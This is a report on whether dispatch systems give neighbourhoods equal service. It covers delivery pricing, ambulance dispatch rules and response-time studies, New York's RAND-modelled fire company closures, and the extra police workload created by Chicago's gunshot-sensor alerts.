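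According to *To Start Up a Start-Up* (2025), most research on same-day delivery tries to maximize a daily measure, such as the number of customers served. Daily measures exclude the orders that reliable service would bring months later, so a dispatch system that maximizes them can repeatedly leave out a neighborhood where demand would have grown.

Prices can have a similar effect. *Stochastic Dynamic Pricing for Same-Day Delivery Routing* (2019) compared two pricing rules in simulations. One raised the price in proportion to distance from the depot, so fewer distant customers chose same-day delivery. The other priced each order by its opportunity cost, which is the value of the later orders the van could no longer serve. When customers clustered around the depot, the opportunity-cost rule produced almost the same rate of same-day deliveries across the whole area. Distant customers could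 realistically choose only the two-hour and four-hour options, but at competitive prices. This may be partly because few customers lived far out, so serving them cost little. When customers were spread evenly, distant ones used the service less under both rules, though they used it more under the opportunity-cost rule than under the distance rule.

Restaurant delivery trips start at many restaurants instead of one depot, so a neighborhood with few restaurants may have little to choose from even if couriers are willing to go there. The companies also set their own delivery boundaries. Hadero cites a 2017 report by the local news site DCist that Amazon's restaurant delivery service, which closed in 2019, left out some Washington neighborhoods, including one of the two ZIP codes in the later lawsuit. This was about five years before Amazon withdrew its parcel trucks.

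In meal delivery, unequal treatment of couriers is easier to document than unequal treatment of customers. *FairFoody* (2022) used data from a large food-delivery platform and found high inequality in couriers' pay, largely because orders were spread unevenly across the city and couriers had to stay within zones. Its proposed system lets couriers cross zones to even out their pay, with only a small increase in average delivery time. The paper leaves open whether customers across the city would share that extra time equally or a few neighborhoods would face long delays.

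Couriers can also fail to serve an address that the company has decided to serve. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026) describes a parcel company whose drivers sometimes record delivery attempts they never made. The same driver gets the undelivered parcel the next day, along with that day's new parcels, because the manager ignores any backlog when assigning work. A driver who avoids a particular street could therefore delay its parcels repeatedly, while the company's records list repeated delivery attempts.

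## Do neighborhoods get equal ambulance service under computer-aided dispatch?

Unlike Amazon, which left a ZIP code off its map, an ambulance service has to answer calls from every address in its area, so unequal service mostly takes the form of longer response times. In New York, where one dispatch system covers the whole city, the average response takes more than two and a half minutes longer in the Bronx than on Staten Island. The dispatch software may contribute to this gap, but station locations, crew workloads and hospital delays also affect how far away the nearest free ambulance is.

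### How the software ranks a call

Computer-aided dispatch is software that records emergency calls, tracks vehicles and recommends or assigns a crew. The call handler asks scripted questions to classify each call. In *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty*, Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento (2026) report that the two most common scripts sort calls into 30 to 40 types of complaint, each with 4 to 17 subtypes. The subtype determines how urgent the call is and which skills the crew needs. If only a few ambulances are free, a dispatcher may keep a less urgent caller waiting in case a worse emergency comes in.

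Call handlers often don't know a patient's race, but they can still treat groups of callers differently. *Ambulance service recognition of health inequalities and activities for reduction* (Bell, Crabtree and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 100 studies from wealthy countries. One found that American call handlers took longer to recognize a cardiac arrest when the caller didn't speak English. Another found that English patients in deprived areas were more likely to get only telephone advice. Telephone advice may be the right response to a minor complaint, so this difference alone doesn't prove worse care.

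The next step is to choose a vehicle. Some dispatch centers give each station a fixed territory, which is simple but ignores traffic. In an example from *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (2026), a fixed-territory rule chose the best station for an address near a boundary in about 56 percent of simulated runs. The closest-available rule avoids this problem by ignoring boundaries. *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services* describes it as widespread among ambulance services.

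### The last ambulance in an area

The closest-available rule can leave an area with much longer waits when it sends away the last free ambulance. In an invented example, ambulance A is in North, and B and C are in South. Each can reach a call in its own zone in 4 minutes and one in the other zone in 20. Someone near the boundary calls about a minor injury, and A is 6 minutes away while B is 8. The rule sends A, so the patient gets help 2 minutes sooner, but the next caller in North waits 20 minutes instead of 4 if A is still busy.

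A preparedness rule tries to prevent this. The simplest score for a zone is

preparedness = (1/t₁ + 1/t₂ + …) ÷ λ

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the minutes each free ambulance would need to reach the zone, and λ is a weight for the zone's demand. If South has twice as many calls as North, the weights are 2 and 1, and the scores are:

| | North | South | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
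| After sending A | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| After sending B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The rule sends B because the worse-prepared zone then has a higher score than it would if A were sent. But if South had four times as many calls as North, South's score after losing B would be only 0.075, and the rule would send A. A preparedness rule therefore protects a quiet area only until a busier area needs the ambulance more.

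The original rule can also send an ambulance from unnecessarily far away, because it treats all waits within a set limit as equal. Guigues and colleagues describe a correction by the researcher Lee that divides the lower score by the ambulance's travel time to the patient in minutes. In the example, this version still sends B from 8 minutes away, but would send A if B were 10 minutes away. Lee also tried a version that lowered the overall score when preparedness was unequal between zones, an idea related to models for choosing station sites fairly.

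Another rule protects coverage. Suppose each ambulance is busy for a fraction *q* of the time, and *k* free ambulances can reach a zone within the limit. Sending one of them away costs the zone

lost coverage = λ(1 − q)q^(k−1)

If *q* is one half, the loss is 0.5λ when a zone's only ambulance leaves and 0.125λ when one of three leaves. The rule is to send the ambulance that causes the smallest total loss across the zones it covers, chosen from those that can reach the patient in time.

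In *Dynamic ambulance dispatching*, Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei (2016) used a simulation of a Dutch region to test a dispatch rule that counts any arrival within the time limit as equally good. The rule therefore readily sends a patient a slower ambulance to keep a faster one in reserve. Compared with sending the closest available ambulance, it reduced the share of late arrivals by 18 percent but made the average response time 37 percent longer. The researchers didn't claim that services should prefer it.

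The coverage rule can be especially bad for remote places. If no free ambulance can reach a patient within the time limit, the rule sends the ambulance whose departure reduces coverage least, even if another is closer. A neighborhood that is always beyond the limit could therefore get slower service than under the closest-available rule.

It is hard to say how much any rule could improve on the closest-available rule. In another Dutch simulation, Jagtenberg (2016) found that the closest-available rule produced about 2.7 times as many late arrivals as a plan made with every call known in advance. Dispatchers cannot know future calls, so much of that difference cannot be eliminated. A better rule reduced the ratio to about 1.9.

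Guigues and colleagues compared a new preparedness rule with nine others using emergency call records from Rio de Janeiro. They penalized each rule for delays, counting a minute four times as heavily for an urgent call as for a less urgent one, and for sending the wrong kind of crew. The new rule usually had the lowest penalty, but not when ambulances were very scarce. No rule consistently did well then, and the researchers concluded that the main problem in such a service is a lack of resources. Their results are averages for the whole city, so some districts may have received worse service under the new rule.

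### Five boroughs, one dispatch system

New York is useful for studying gaps in ambulance service between areas because all five boroughs share a central dispatch system. *Inequities in urban emergency medical services* (Salley, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 15.3 million ambulance responses there from 2010 to 2020.

| Borough | Average response time | Longer than Staten Island by |
|---|---|---|
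| Bronx | 611 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Manhattan | 582 seconds | 127 seconds |
| Brooklyn | 543 seconds | 88 seconds |
| Queens | 507 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Staten Island | 455 seconds | – |

With so many responses, chance can't explain these differences, but the standardized effects are small. Salley and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a gap in standard deviations, like the Cohen's *d* in the Chicago fare study. It is 0.22 between the Bronx and Staten Island, and 0.09 for all pairs of boroughs combined.

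The effects are small mainly because individual response times vary so much. A gap of 157 seconds and a *g* of 0.22 imply a standard deviation of about 12 minutes, which is longer than the average response in any borough, so some responses must have taken far longer than average. The borough is therefore a poor predictor of how long one caller will wait, but a typical delay of two and a half minutes could still be decisive in a cardiac arrest. Guigues and colleagues report that, for many other emergencies, studies have found no clear link between response time and survival.

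The averages also combine urgent and minor calls, so part of the gap could come from a different mix of emergencies. Suppose that urgent calls take 7 minutes and all others take 12, wherever the caller lives. A borough where 60 percent of calls are urgent would average 9 minutes, and one where 30 percent are urgent would average 10.5, even though equally urgent calls take the same time in both. Comparing only the most urgent calls would give much better evidence of unequal service.

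Poverty doesn't easily explain Manhattan's second-slowest average, since the borough is far richer than the Bronx. Heavy traffic probably slows ambulances there, and commuters and visitors add to the calls. Each borough is also large and varied. Manhattan's average combines Harlem with the Upper East Side, and Staten Island's could hide a neighborhood with very slow service. The study shows that service differs between boroughs, but it can't show which neighborhoods are worst off.

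Salley and colleagues report a correlation of 0.69 between social vulnerability and response time, but across only five boroughs, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a fifth of the time. They also tested 19 possible explanations on 1.36 million responses from 2020, and four remained in their statistical model: disability, low education, traffic and the number of volunteer emergency programs.

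Each explanatory variable has only five values, one for each borough, so having 1.36 million responses doesn't solve the problem. Four variables and a constant can usually fit five averages perfectly, even if the variables have nothing to do with ambulances. The model also links more volunteer programs with slower responses, although the researchers describe a shortage of them as the problem. The borough averages are reliable, but the explanations for them are little more than guesses. The data for this part came from the first year of the pandemic.

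Across the city, most of the delay came after the service assigned an ambulance. It assigned one within 90 seconds in about 90 percent of cases, but the drive took 5 minutes or less in only 30 percent. Dispatch may still contribute to the delay, because a drive can be long when dispatchers have already sent the nearest ambulance to someone else. A drive can also be long because the station is far away or the streets are congested.

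### How far away the stations are

*Rapid Access to Emergency Medical Services Within Historically Redlined Areas* (Berry, Obiajulu and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of station locations by calculating which residents of 236 cities now live more than a five-minute drive from an emergency medical station. In the 1930s, the federal Home Owners' Loan Corporation graded districts in these cities from A, the most desirable for lending, to D, which it called hazardous. Lenders often denied mortgages in grade D districts, a practice now known as redlining.

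| | Without five-minute access, grade A | Without five-minute access, grade D |
|---|---|---|
| All 236 cities | 4.36% | 7.06% |
| East | 5.35% | 10.91% |
| South | 7.89% | 8.54% |
| Great Lakes | 1.01% | 2.96% |
| Western Plains | 4.51% | 6.80% |
| West | 0% | 0.61% |

About 764,000 people in grade D areas lack five-minute access. If the grade A rate applied there, about 290,000 fewer people would lack it. More than two-thirds of the 764,000 live in the East, so a national policy would help less than new stations in a few eastern cities.

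Access doesn't get worse with each lower grade, although it should if redlining had steadily pushed stations away from lower-graded districts. In grade B areas 5.23 percent of residents lack access, compared with 4.52 percent in grade C areas, although C was the worse grade. In the South, grade A areas have worse access than both B and C. The grade D result may still reflect a lasting effect of redlining, but the study can't separate that effect from everything else that has shaped these cities since the 1930s.

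The figures come from modeled drive times, not dispatch records. Berry and colleagues used average car speeds from traffic data and measured from the population center of each small census area. Their model counts fire and rescue stations as well as ambulance stations, and it doesn't account for whether a crew is free. A resident who lives two minutes from a station has good access in the model even if that station's only ambulance is usually out. The study is good evidence that some neighborhoods start at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show how long anyone there waits.

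### Busy crews and slow hospitals

Two areas with the same stations and the same dispatch rule can get very different service if one has more calls. The average number of busy ambulances is calls per hour multiplied by hours per job. In the invented example below, two districts of equal size each have ten ambulances and don't share them.

| | Quieter district | Busier district |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per hour | 5 | 8 |
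| Average free ambulances, 60-minute jobs | 5 | 2 |
| Average free ambulances, 72-minute jobs | 4 | 0.4 |

When jobs take 60 minutes, the nearest free ambulance is about 1.6 times as far away in the busier district as in the quieter one, according to the square-root law. Adding 12 minutes to each job increases the distance to the nearest free ambulance by about 12 percent in the quieter district. In the busier district, it uses up nearly all the spare capacity, so many callers would have to wait for a crew to finish another job.

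Slow hospital handovers can add that much time, because an ambulance crew can't answer another call until hospital staff take over its patient. *Racial and Socioeconomic Disparities in California Ambulance Patient Offload Times* (Shteyler, Feldmeier and colleagues, 2025) covers 5.9 million handovers from January 2021 to June 2023, which took about 43 minutes on average. The typical agency averaged 13 minutes in the quarter of local agencies with the shortest handovers and 51 minutes in the quarter with the longest.

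Handovers were longer in areas with more Black residents. An increase in the Black share of the population from 1.6 to 4.9 percent was associated with handovers 17.4 minutes longer, or 11.8 minutes longer after adjusting for poverty, age and other factors. The adjusted figure is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from about 2 to 22 minutes, because the 5.9 million handovers come from only 34 agencies. Each agency covers at least one whole county, so the study doesn't compare neighborhoods.

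Hospitals in these areas must be slower for patients of every race, because individual discrimination at the hospital door couldn't produce a difference this large by itself. If Black patients made up the same share of handovers as of residents, and only they waited longer, each additional Black patient would have to wait almost nine hours longer to raise the average by 17.4 minutes. Shteyler and colleagues suggest that emergency departments serving more Black patients may have too few staff or beds. Big-city hospitals could also be more crowded for other reasons, and the researchers couldn't separate urban from rural areas within an agency.

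They cite other research linking long handovers to slower responses, but didn't measure response times themselves. The effect could also spread well beyond the neighborhoods near a crowded hospital. When all the local ambulances are waiting at the hospital, the closest-available rule sends one from the next area, which then has less cover. Better dispatch software can change which area has less cover, but it can't make the hospital accept patients sooner.

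In a national study of cardiac arrests, the larger delays also came after the ambulance arrived. *A US National Study of the Association Between Income and Ambulance Response* (Hsia, Huang and colleagues, 2018) compared 63,600 cases from 2014 by the median income of the ZIP code. It measured response time from dispatch, not from when the call came in. Ambulances took 0.3 minutes longer to arrive in the poorest quarter of ZIP codes than in the richest, after adjustment for time of day, region and whether the ZIP code was urban. Crews then spent 2.8 minutes longer at the scene and 0.6 minutes longer driving to the hospital, and the total time was 3.8 minutes longer.

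Without adjustment, the gap in arrival times was 0.8 minutes. Much of that gap seems to come from geography, because 93 percent of cases in the richest ZIP codes were urban, compared with 61 percent in the poorest. A rural patient still waits the full time, so the smaller, adjusted gap is more useful for judging whether income itself matters than for describing what patients in poor areas experience. Service also did not improve steadily with income. In the second-poorest quarter, ambulances arrived about as fast as in the richest and finished the whole job slightly sooner.

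The study may understate the harm of slow arrivals because it includes only patients taken to a hospital by ambulance, which leaves out anyone who died at home because help came too late. Among the patients it covers, about three-quarters of the extra time was spent at the scene, which a different dispatch rule would do little to shorten. Hsia and colleagues mention that building access and scene safety can affect a crew's time, but they didn't test which of these caused the delay.

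Racial gaps in response times may also come from where people live. In Bell and colleagues' map of 100 studies, one American study attributed racial differences in response times to where people lived rather than to bias in the service, and another found little or no racial gap. Twelve of the studies covered response performance, and several found slower responses in deprived or rural areas. The ride-hailing simulation in Chicago also suggested that location affects service.

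### What happened when services changed their software

The best way to measure how dispatch software affects neighborhoods would be to compare the gap between neighborhoods before and after an ambulance service changed its system, but most studies don't do this. *Dynamic ambulance relocation* (Becker, Kurland and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies of moving idle ambulances to improve cover, only two of which had tested a method in live operation. The studies measured outcomes such as response time, crew workload and distance driven. None measured gaps between neighborhoods or reported the effect on patients' health or on response times in rural areas.

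Three of the studies report average time savings, ranging from 44 to 160 seconds. In the study with the largest savings, ambulances also drove 8 to 32 percent farther. Moving an ambulance to cover one area can leave another uncovered, and Becker and colleagues warn that a shorter average may mean longer waits for some patients, especially in rural areas. Still, van Buuren, Jagtenberg and colleagues (2018) report in *Ambulance dispatch center pilots proactive relocation policies to enhance effectiveness* that a Dutch dispatch center tried two repositioning policies for 12 weeks and then adopted them permanently.

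Other changes affect only one step of the response. *Saving Time Saves Lives* compared crews' performance before and after an ambulance service replaced its alert tones for cardiac arrests with digitized speech. It used satellite tracking to measure how soon each ambulance started moving. This measure helps in judging the alerts but doesn't show which neighborhood gets the closest crew.

A project in Anyang, China, comes closer to a test of automated dispatch. *Implementation of an AI-enabled multimodal emergency care system* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers three counties with 2.1 million people and 47 emergency vehicles. The new system assigns vehicles using their live locations and traffic data. For suspected cardiac emergencies and other critical cases, the median response time fell from 9.8 minutes in 2022 to 6.7 minutes in the second half of 2023. It fell by 4.2 minutes in rural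 areas and 2.1 minutes in urban ones, so any earlier rural disadvantage would have narrowed.

The software probably caused only part of the rural improvement. Liu and colleagues estimate that automatic assignment saved 45 seconds per call and that alerting ambulances and hospitals at the same time saved another 30 to 40. Better routing saved 68 seconds in urban areas. Together these savings are enough to explain the urban improvement, but the first two account for only about a third of the rural one. The counties also got new equipment and training in 2023, and China's strict COVID controls were in force for most of the baseline year. The study had no comparison region, covered only 1,208 patients, and included a researcher who worked for a medical technology company. It also compared urban areas with rural ones rather than comparing neighborhoods.

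The artificial intelligence in Anyang's system mostly helped after a crew had reached the patient. One model predicted whether a patient would deteriorate, and another checked heart tracings for signs of a heart attack. AI call triage instead helps a call handler decide how urgent a call is before a crew has seen the patient. It could reduce the delay in recognizing a cardiac arrest when the caller doesn't speak English, or lengthen it if the software handles some languages poorly. A test that reports only overall accuracy could miss such a difference, because a tool can do well on average while failing a small group of callers.

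Bell and colleagues found only five studies of attempts to reduce inequalities in ambulance care. One changed how call handlers gave resuscitation instructions by telephone. The others involved stroke awareness campaigns, health sessions led by paramedics, and a Spanish-language line for enrolling patients in research. None tested a different rule for choosing which ambulance to send.

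## What happened when New York used response-time models to close fire companies?

Studies of ambulance software seldom report how a new system affected different neighborhoods. Much more is known about New York's fire department, which used computer models in the 1970s to help choose which fire companies to close. A fire company is a crew with its own vehicle, usually an engine that pumps water or a truck that carries ladders. Many of the closures were in poor, mostly Black and Puerto Rican neighborhoods where fires were already common, and people still disagree about how much of the later destruction the closures caused.

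### The RAND Fire Project

According to Green and Kolesar, fire alarms in the city rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the department's resources hardly grew. Some companies answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, nearly one an hour. Mayor John Lindsay's administration turned to the RAND Corporation, a research organization known for military analysis, and the two set up the New York City-RAND Institute. Its Fire Project ran from January 1968 to September 1975. Kolesar worked on it, so this history is partly an insider's account.

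The city had wanted a better communications system, but the team came to think that the number and location of fire companies mattered more. They spent months cleaning up punch cards that recorded five years of alarms. They then built a simulation of the department, because testing new rules on real fires would have been expensive or dangerous.

In *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, Carter and Ignall (1970) discussed using "internal" measures of performance, such as response time, as stand-ins for "global" ones, such as deaths and property damage. In *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (1975), as quoted by Thomson (2012), the team presumed that faster responses would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown."

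The presumption is reasonable, but without knowing the magnitude, nobody could say whether a minute saved in a crowded tenement was worth more than a minute saved in a street of detached houses. Edward Ignall, a member of the team, proposed using old fire records to find out. His memo survives in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, an account by Wallace and Wallace (2017), two researchers who have campaigned against the closures since the 1970s. Ignall warned that the records gave only distances, not response times, and that some fires burned for a long time before anyone noticed them.

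### How the models chose a company

The first model estimated the average response time in each region of the city. It applied the square-root law to the companies that were free:

response time = *k* × √(area ÷ (companies − average number busy))

The department divided the city into 21 regions and assigned each region one of seven hazard types, such as high-rise offices or dense housing with a high fire risk. The fire commissioner, John O'Hagan, said in a sworn statement, quoted by federal judge Cannella (1974) in *Towns v. Beame*, that the department then looked for regions where response times were disproportionately low for their hazard type. It picked companies within those regions after calculating the effect on distances, response times and workload.

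From 1975 the department also used a firehouse-siting model, which estimated the travel time to every alarm box in a region before and after each possible closure. It accounted for how often each box had sent alarms, so it gave some protection to the streets with the most alarms. But it chose only among companies in a region that the first model had already marked for a cut.

Wallace and Wallace object that the team timed about 2,000 runs by only 15 vehicles, 11 of them in Lower Manhattan and none engines. Green and Kolesar reply, in effect, that researchers have since confirmed the travel-time formula in other cities. The formula may well be sound, but it covers only the trip to the alarm box. Wallace and Wallace say that getting water onto the fire can take another two to ten minutes, and longer in a crowded tenement than in a one-family house.

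### The closures

In November 1972 the fire department disbanded six of its roughly 375 companies and moved seven others. The project team called the result "a more equitable distribution." In *Maye v. Lindsay*, a federal judge, Stewart (1972), noted that Harlem, the South Bronx and Bedford-Stuyvesant would go from 72 engines to 67, a loss of five, while the whole city lost six companies.

The department also adopted a policy called adaptive response, under which dispatchers sent fewer vehicles to alarms that were probably false or minor. In a pilot that began in the South Bronx in 1969, they sent two engines and one ladder truck instead of three engines and two trucks. Companies that skipped a false alarm were free for the next fire, and Green and Kolesar report that the policy eased workloads in the busiest parts of the Bronx and Brooklyn. But if the alarm was real, the first crews arrived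 with less help.

New alarm boxes with a voice link increased this risk for some callers. According to Wallace and Wallace, the department installed them first in the South Bronx, East Harlem and Brownsville, and sent only one engine if nobody spoke. Some people left before the dispatcher came on the line, and others struggled to explain in English where the fire was.

More closures followed as the city ran out of money, but sources count them differently.

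| Source | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Green and Kolesar | To 1978 | 24 company locations closed, 10 companies permanently disbanded |
| The Wallaces, as reported by Thomson | 1972–1975 | 35 companies cut |
| Wolfe | 1965–1977 | 28 companies disbanded, 23 opened |

The last row comes from a rebuttal by a member of O'Hagan's family, Wolfe, in *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*. It leaves out special units such as fireboats and squads. The department disbanded 45 of these units and opened 25. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a closure. In 1972, for example, the department disbanded a backup ladder company in the Bronx and formed a new one at the same address.

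The starting year matters even more. By Wolfe's count, the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five. But that count starts in 1965, so it includes companies the city added as alarms rose sharply, before the closures began. Wallace and Wallace say that the firefighters' unions won 16 new companies for poor neighborhoods in 1968 alone. The Bronx could therefore have had more companies in 1977 than in 1965 but fewer than in 1971.

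### Equal response times and equal risk

The city had put many companies in the districts with the most fires, so those districts had short response times. Under a rule that evens out response times, these districts appear to have companies to spare. Thomson calls this choosing equal access over protecting life and property.

In an invented example, two neighborhoods, Busy and Quiet, have the same area and hazard type. Busy has nine fire companies and Quiet has four. Each neighborhood's response time is 12 minutes divided by the square root of its number of companies.

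| | Response time now | After losing one company | Fires a year | Total added delay a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 4.0 min | 4.2 min | 900 | 218 min |
| Quiet | 6.0 min | 6.9 min | 100 | 93 min |

The equalizing rule closes a company in Busy, although this adds more than twice as much delay as closing one in Quiet. The rule would be right if Busy had fewer than about 3.8 times as many fires as Quiet, because closing a company in Busy would then add less total delay.

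The example also doesn't account for companies already at other alarms. If four of Busy's nine companies are usually out, losing one raises the response time by 12 percent instead of 6. The RAND model allowed for this on average, but an average doesn't show the evenings when almost every company is out.

Equalizing risk, equalizing response times and minimizing total delay require different allocations of fire companies. Suppose that damage from each fire is proportional to the response time, and that one district has three times as many fires as another with the same area and population. To equalize response times, the city would give both districts the same number of companies. To minimize total delay, it would give the first district about twice as many as the second. To equalize residents' expected damage, it would have to cut the first district's response time to a third of the second's,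 which would take nine times as many companies as in the second. A city could not equalize risk this way for long, so it would also have to prevent fires, for instance by enforcing housing codes.

RAND's model compared regions only with others of the same hazard type, so its defenders can argue that it did not treat a tenement district like a suburb. That argument depends on how well the types matched the actual danger. Wallace and Wallace say that East Flatbush, Astoria and Riverdale shared a type despite very different housing and population density. If a region with frequent fires was grouped with quieter ones, its short response time would still suggest that it had more fire companies than it needed.

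In *Towns v. Beame*, residents tried to stop eight closures the day before they were due. Their witnesses testified that seven of the eight areas were at least 90 percent minority. Judge Cannella doubted that more than five were minority areas, but he accepted seven for the sake of argument and still ruled for the city, calling the location of the closures "a fortuitous circumstance" produced by neutral data. Because the case was about racial discrimination, the ruling didn't settle whether the city's rule for choosing closures measured the right thing.

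### What officials decided

The mayor's office asked for more closures in 1974 because of the budget crisis. The department used the models to find the closures that seemed likely to do the least harm, not to decide how many companies to close.

Sources disagree about how closely the department followed the models. Wallace and Wallace say that the first model was the sole basis for the cuts of 1972 and 1974. Wolfe says that RAND "was not in the room when the decisions were made." RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) says that recent changes rested "partially" on its analysis. Green and Kolesar write that other considerations also played a part, "some overtly political."

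The middle position is the most believable. Green and Kolesar wrote their article to celebrate the influence of such models, so they had little reason to exaggerate the role of politics. The journalist Joe Flood goes further in *The Fires*. According to a review in City Limits, he argues that O'Hagan and the institute read the numbers selectively, closing backup companies in poor areas and sparing quiet firehouses in wealthy ones. Wolfe objects that Flood cites no internal department document showing how O'Hagan made his choices.

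Politics also affected which companies reopened. Wallace and Wallace report that the city reopened them mainly in racially integrated areas that seemed likely to gentrify, where residents had the influence to fight the cuts and find experts to challenge the models.

The firefighters' union also limited the options. Alarms peaked in the evening, but the same number of companies was on duty around the clock. The RAND team drew up several schedules that would have matched crews to alarms more closely, but union opposition defeated them all. Closing a company, by contrast, removed it at all hours, including the evening peak.

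### Did the closures make the fires worse?

*Urban Fire as an Unstabilized Parasite* (Wallace and Wallace, 1983) says the cuts started a fire epidemic that spread across the city and kept recurring, with one outbreak in Bushwick, Brooklyn, from 1976 to 1978. The proposed mechanism is plausible. When companies are busy at one fire, the next has longer to grow. Landlords abandon burned buildings and then the ones nearby, and empty buildings are more likely to burn.

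The closures may have made the fire epidemic worse, but they can't have started it. Alarms had nearly doubled by 1968, and the Wallaces themselves say that fires became contagious that year, four years before the first closures.

The Wallaces took their criticism to the journal *Management Science* in 1980. Their *Communications—Rand-HUD Fire Models* responded to an article about the spread of such models to other cities by Jan Chaiken, a member of the RAND team. It questioned the team's competence and professional responsibility. The team's reply, *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, complained that the Wallaces were repeating allegations more than three years old and that Chaiken's article barely mentioned New York. The team may have been right that the article was a poor target, but that does not bear on whether the closures did harm.

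Wolfe reports that fire deaths fell from 310 in 1970 to 245 in 1975, even as the department shrank and fires increased. Wolfe's figures also show that building fires peaked at 56,810 in 1976 and fell by 21 percent over the next two years, although the department changed its categories in 1977. Neither trend rules out serious harm, because a fire can destroy a family's home without killing anyone, and fires may have declined partly because so many of the most vulnerable buildings were already gone. Wolfe also cites a study that found no rise in deaths per building fire from 1967 to 1972, but this period ended just as the closures began.

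More recent research puts much of the blame on insurance. From 1968, many states set up Fair Access to Insurance Requirements (FAIR) plans for owners whom private insurers had turned away. The plans often paid more than a building was worth, so an owner could profit from a fire. *The Bronx Is Burning* (Ellen, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) compared neighborhoods that private insurers had abandoned with other neighborhoods in the same cities. It looked at both groups before and after 1968, in states with and without early plans. In the abandoned neighborhoods, the plans led to the loss of about 313 older homes per census tract, or 30 percent of the average number in 1950.

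In a separate comparison of 43 cities, those in early-FAIR states had 32 percent more building fires after 1968 than would otherwise be expected. Ellen and colleagues calculate that this meant about 13,000 extra fires in New York in 1978. If so, insurance would account for nearly three in ten of the 44,670 building fires the department counted that year. The housing estimate is stronger than the fire estimate because it compares neighborhoods within cities as well as between states, but neither measures the effect of closing fire companies.

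The historian Bench Ansfield also blames landlords, arguing that the fires "weren't lit for protest but rather for profit" (Temple University, 2025). Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx*, a review of Ansfield's book, reports that the Bronx lost about 100,000 homes to arson and abandonment between 1970 and 1981, while its public housing hardly burned at all. Public housing depended on the same fire department, but nobody could collect insurance by burning it. This difference is good evidence that profit mattered, though public housing may also have been newer and harder to burn than the old tenements.

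The share of fires that were arson is uncertain. City Limits repeats Flood's figure of 7 percent, but a fire chief quoted by Wolfe estimated in 1977 that 25 to 40 percent of building fires were deliberate. The department didn't investigate every suspicious fire, and during the 1975 fiscal crisis it was down to 35 fire marshals for that work. If the cut made arsonists less likely to be caught, it could have encouraged more fires, an effect that a response-time model would not include.

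Arson and the closures could each have contributed. Insurance helps explain why so many fires started, and a missing fire company could help explain why some of them destroyed a whole building instead of one apartment. To measure the second effect, researchers would need to compare damage per fire before and after a closure, both in areas that lost a company and in similar areas that didn't. The closures likely did some harm, but without that comparison no one can say what share of the lost homes they account for.

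### The closure lists of 2003 and 2011

New York closed six more fire companies in 2003, and in May 2011 the department listed another 20 for closure. Thomson, a fire-operations consultant, mapped these 26 cuts and found that 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. By Thomson's count, 27 of the 35 cuts in the 1970s were in the areas of greatest need.

Thomson's figure of 21 out of 26 doesn't show that the closures fell disproportionately on high-need areas, because Thomson doesn't say how many of the city's other firehouses were also in or next to such areas. The city had built firehouses where fires were common, so even a random list of closures would have included many in or near high-need areas.

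Thomson also argues that the department mostly chose areas with short response times. The figures for the 2011 list support this only in part. The citywide average response time to serious fires was 4 minutes 1 second from 2002 to 2010. Twelve of the 20 listed companies were in council districts with faster averages, and eight were in slower ones. In the Queens district around Engine 306, crews took more than four minutes to reach 73 percent of serious fires, so equalizing response times can't explain why that company was on the list.

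The evidence on who lived near the fires is clearer. Thomson divided the city's census tracts into those with more than nine serious fires over the period and those with nine or fewer. In the high-fire tracts, 22 percent of residents were poor, compared with 14 percent in the others. The high-fire tracts had 3.4 times as many serious fires on average, but they also had more people, so their rate per resident was a little under twice as high.

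The department's criteria in 2011 were response times, the number of runs and a measure of workload. According to Thomson, the workload measure counted food burning on a stove the same as a serious fire. Yet in its strategic plan for 2009–2010, the department had promised to direct building inspections to the neighborhoods at greatest risk of serious fire.

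## What did automatic gunshot alerts do to other emergency calls?

New York's fire closures lengthened response times by removing crews, but a neighborhood can also lose service when the crews it keeps get more urgent work. In 2017, Chicago began installing acoustic gunshot sensors district by district, and their alerts added to police officers' urgent work. The most detailed study of the change found that officers then took longer to reach people who called 911 about other emergencies.

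### From a sound to a police car

The system, ShotSpotter, is made by the company SoundThinking. It uses microphones on buildings and streetlights, and its software picks out sounds that could be gunfire and calculates where they came from. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024) describes how Chicago handled these alerts. A reviewer at the company checked each recording to weed out false alarms. The company then sent the location and number of shots to a police support center, whose staff told the city's 911 dispatchers to send officers, even if no one had called.

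Chicago gave these alerts Priority 1, the same rank as 911 calls about an imminent threat to life, bodily injury or major property damage. The same officers answered both. They had to search within 25 meters of each alert's location for victims, witnesses and evidence, which took about 20 minutes. Once all the sensors were running, the city sent officers to about 70 alerts a day. More than three officers went to a typical alert, so the alerts used roughly 75 hours of officers' time a day.

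How much this delays other callers depends on how busy the officers already are. Suppose a district has ten police cars, a job takes 40 minutes on average, and dispatchers handle requests in the order they arrive. If requests come in at random, a standard queueing formula gives

average wait for a free car = chance that all cars are busy × job length ÷ (cars − average number busy)

In this invented district, alerts add enough work to occupy half a car on average.

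| | Cars busy on average | Chance that all are busy | Average wait for a free car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet shift, no alerts | 6 | 10% | 1.0 min |
| Quiet shift, with alerts | 6.5 | 15% | 1.8 min |
| Busy shift, no alerts | 7.5 | 31% | 4.9 min |
| Busy shift, with alerts | 8 | 41% | 8.2 min |

The same extra work adds about 45 seconds to the average wait on the quiet shift and more than three minutes on the busy one.

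### The rollout across Chicago

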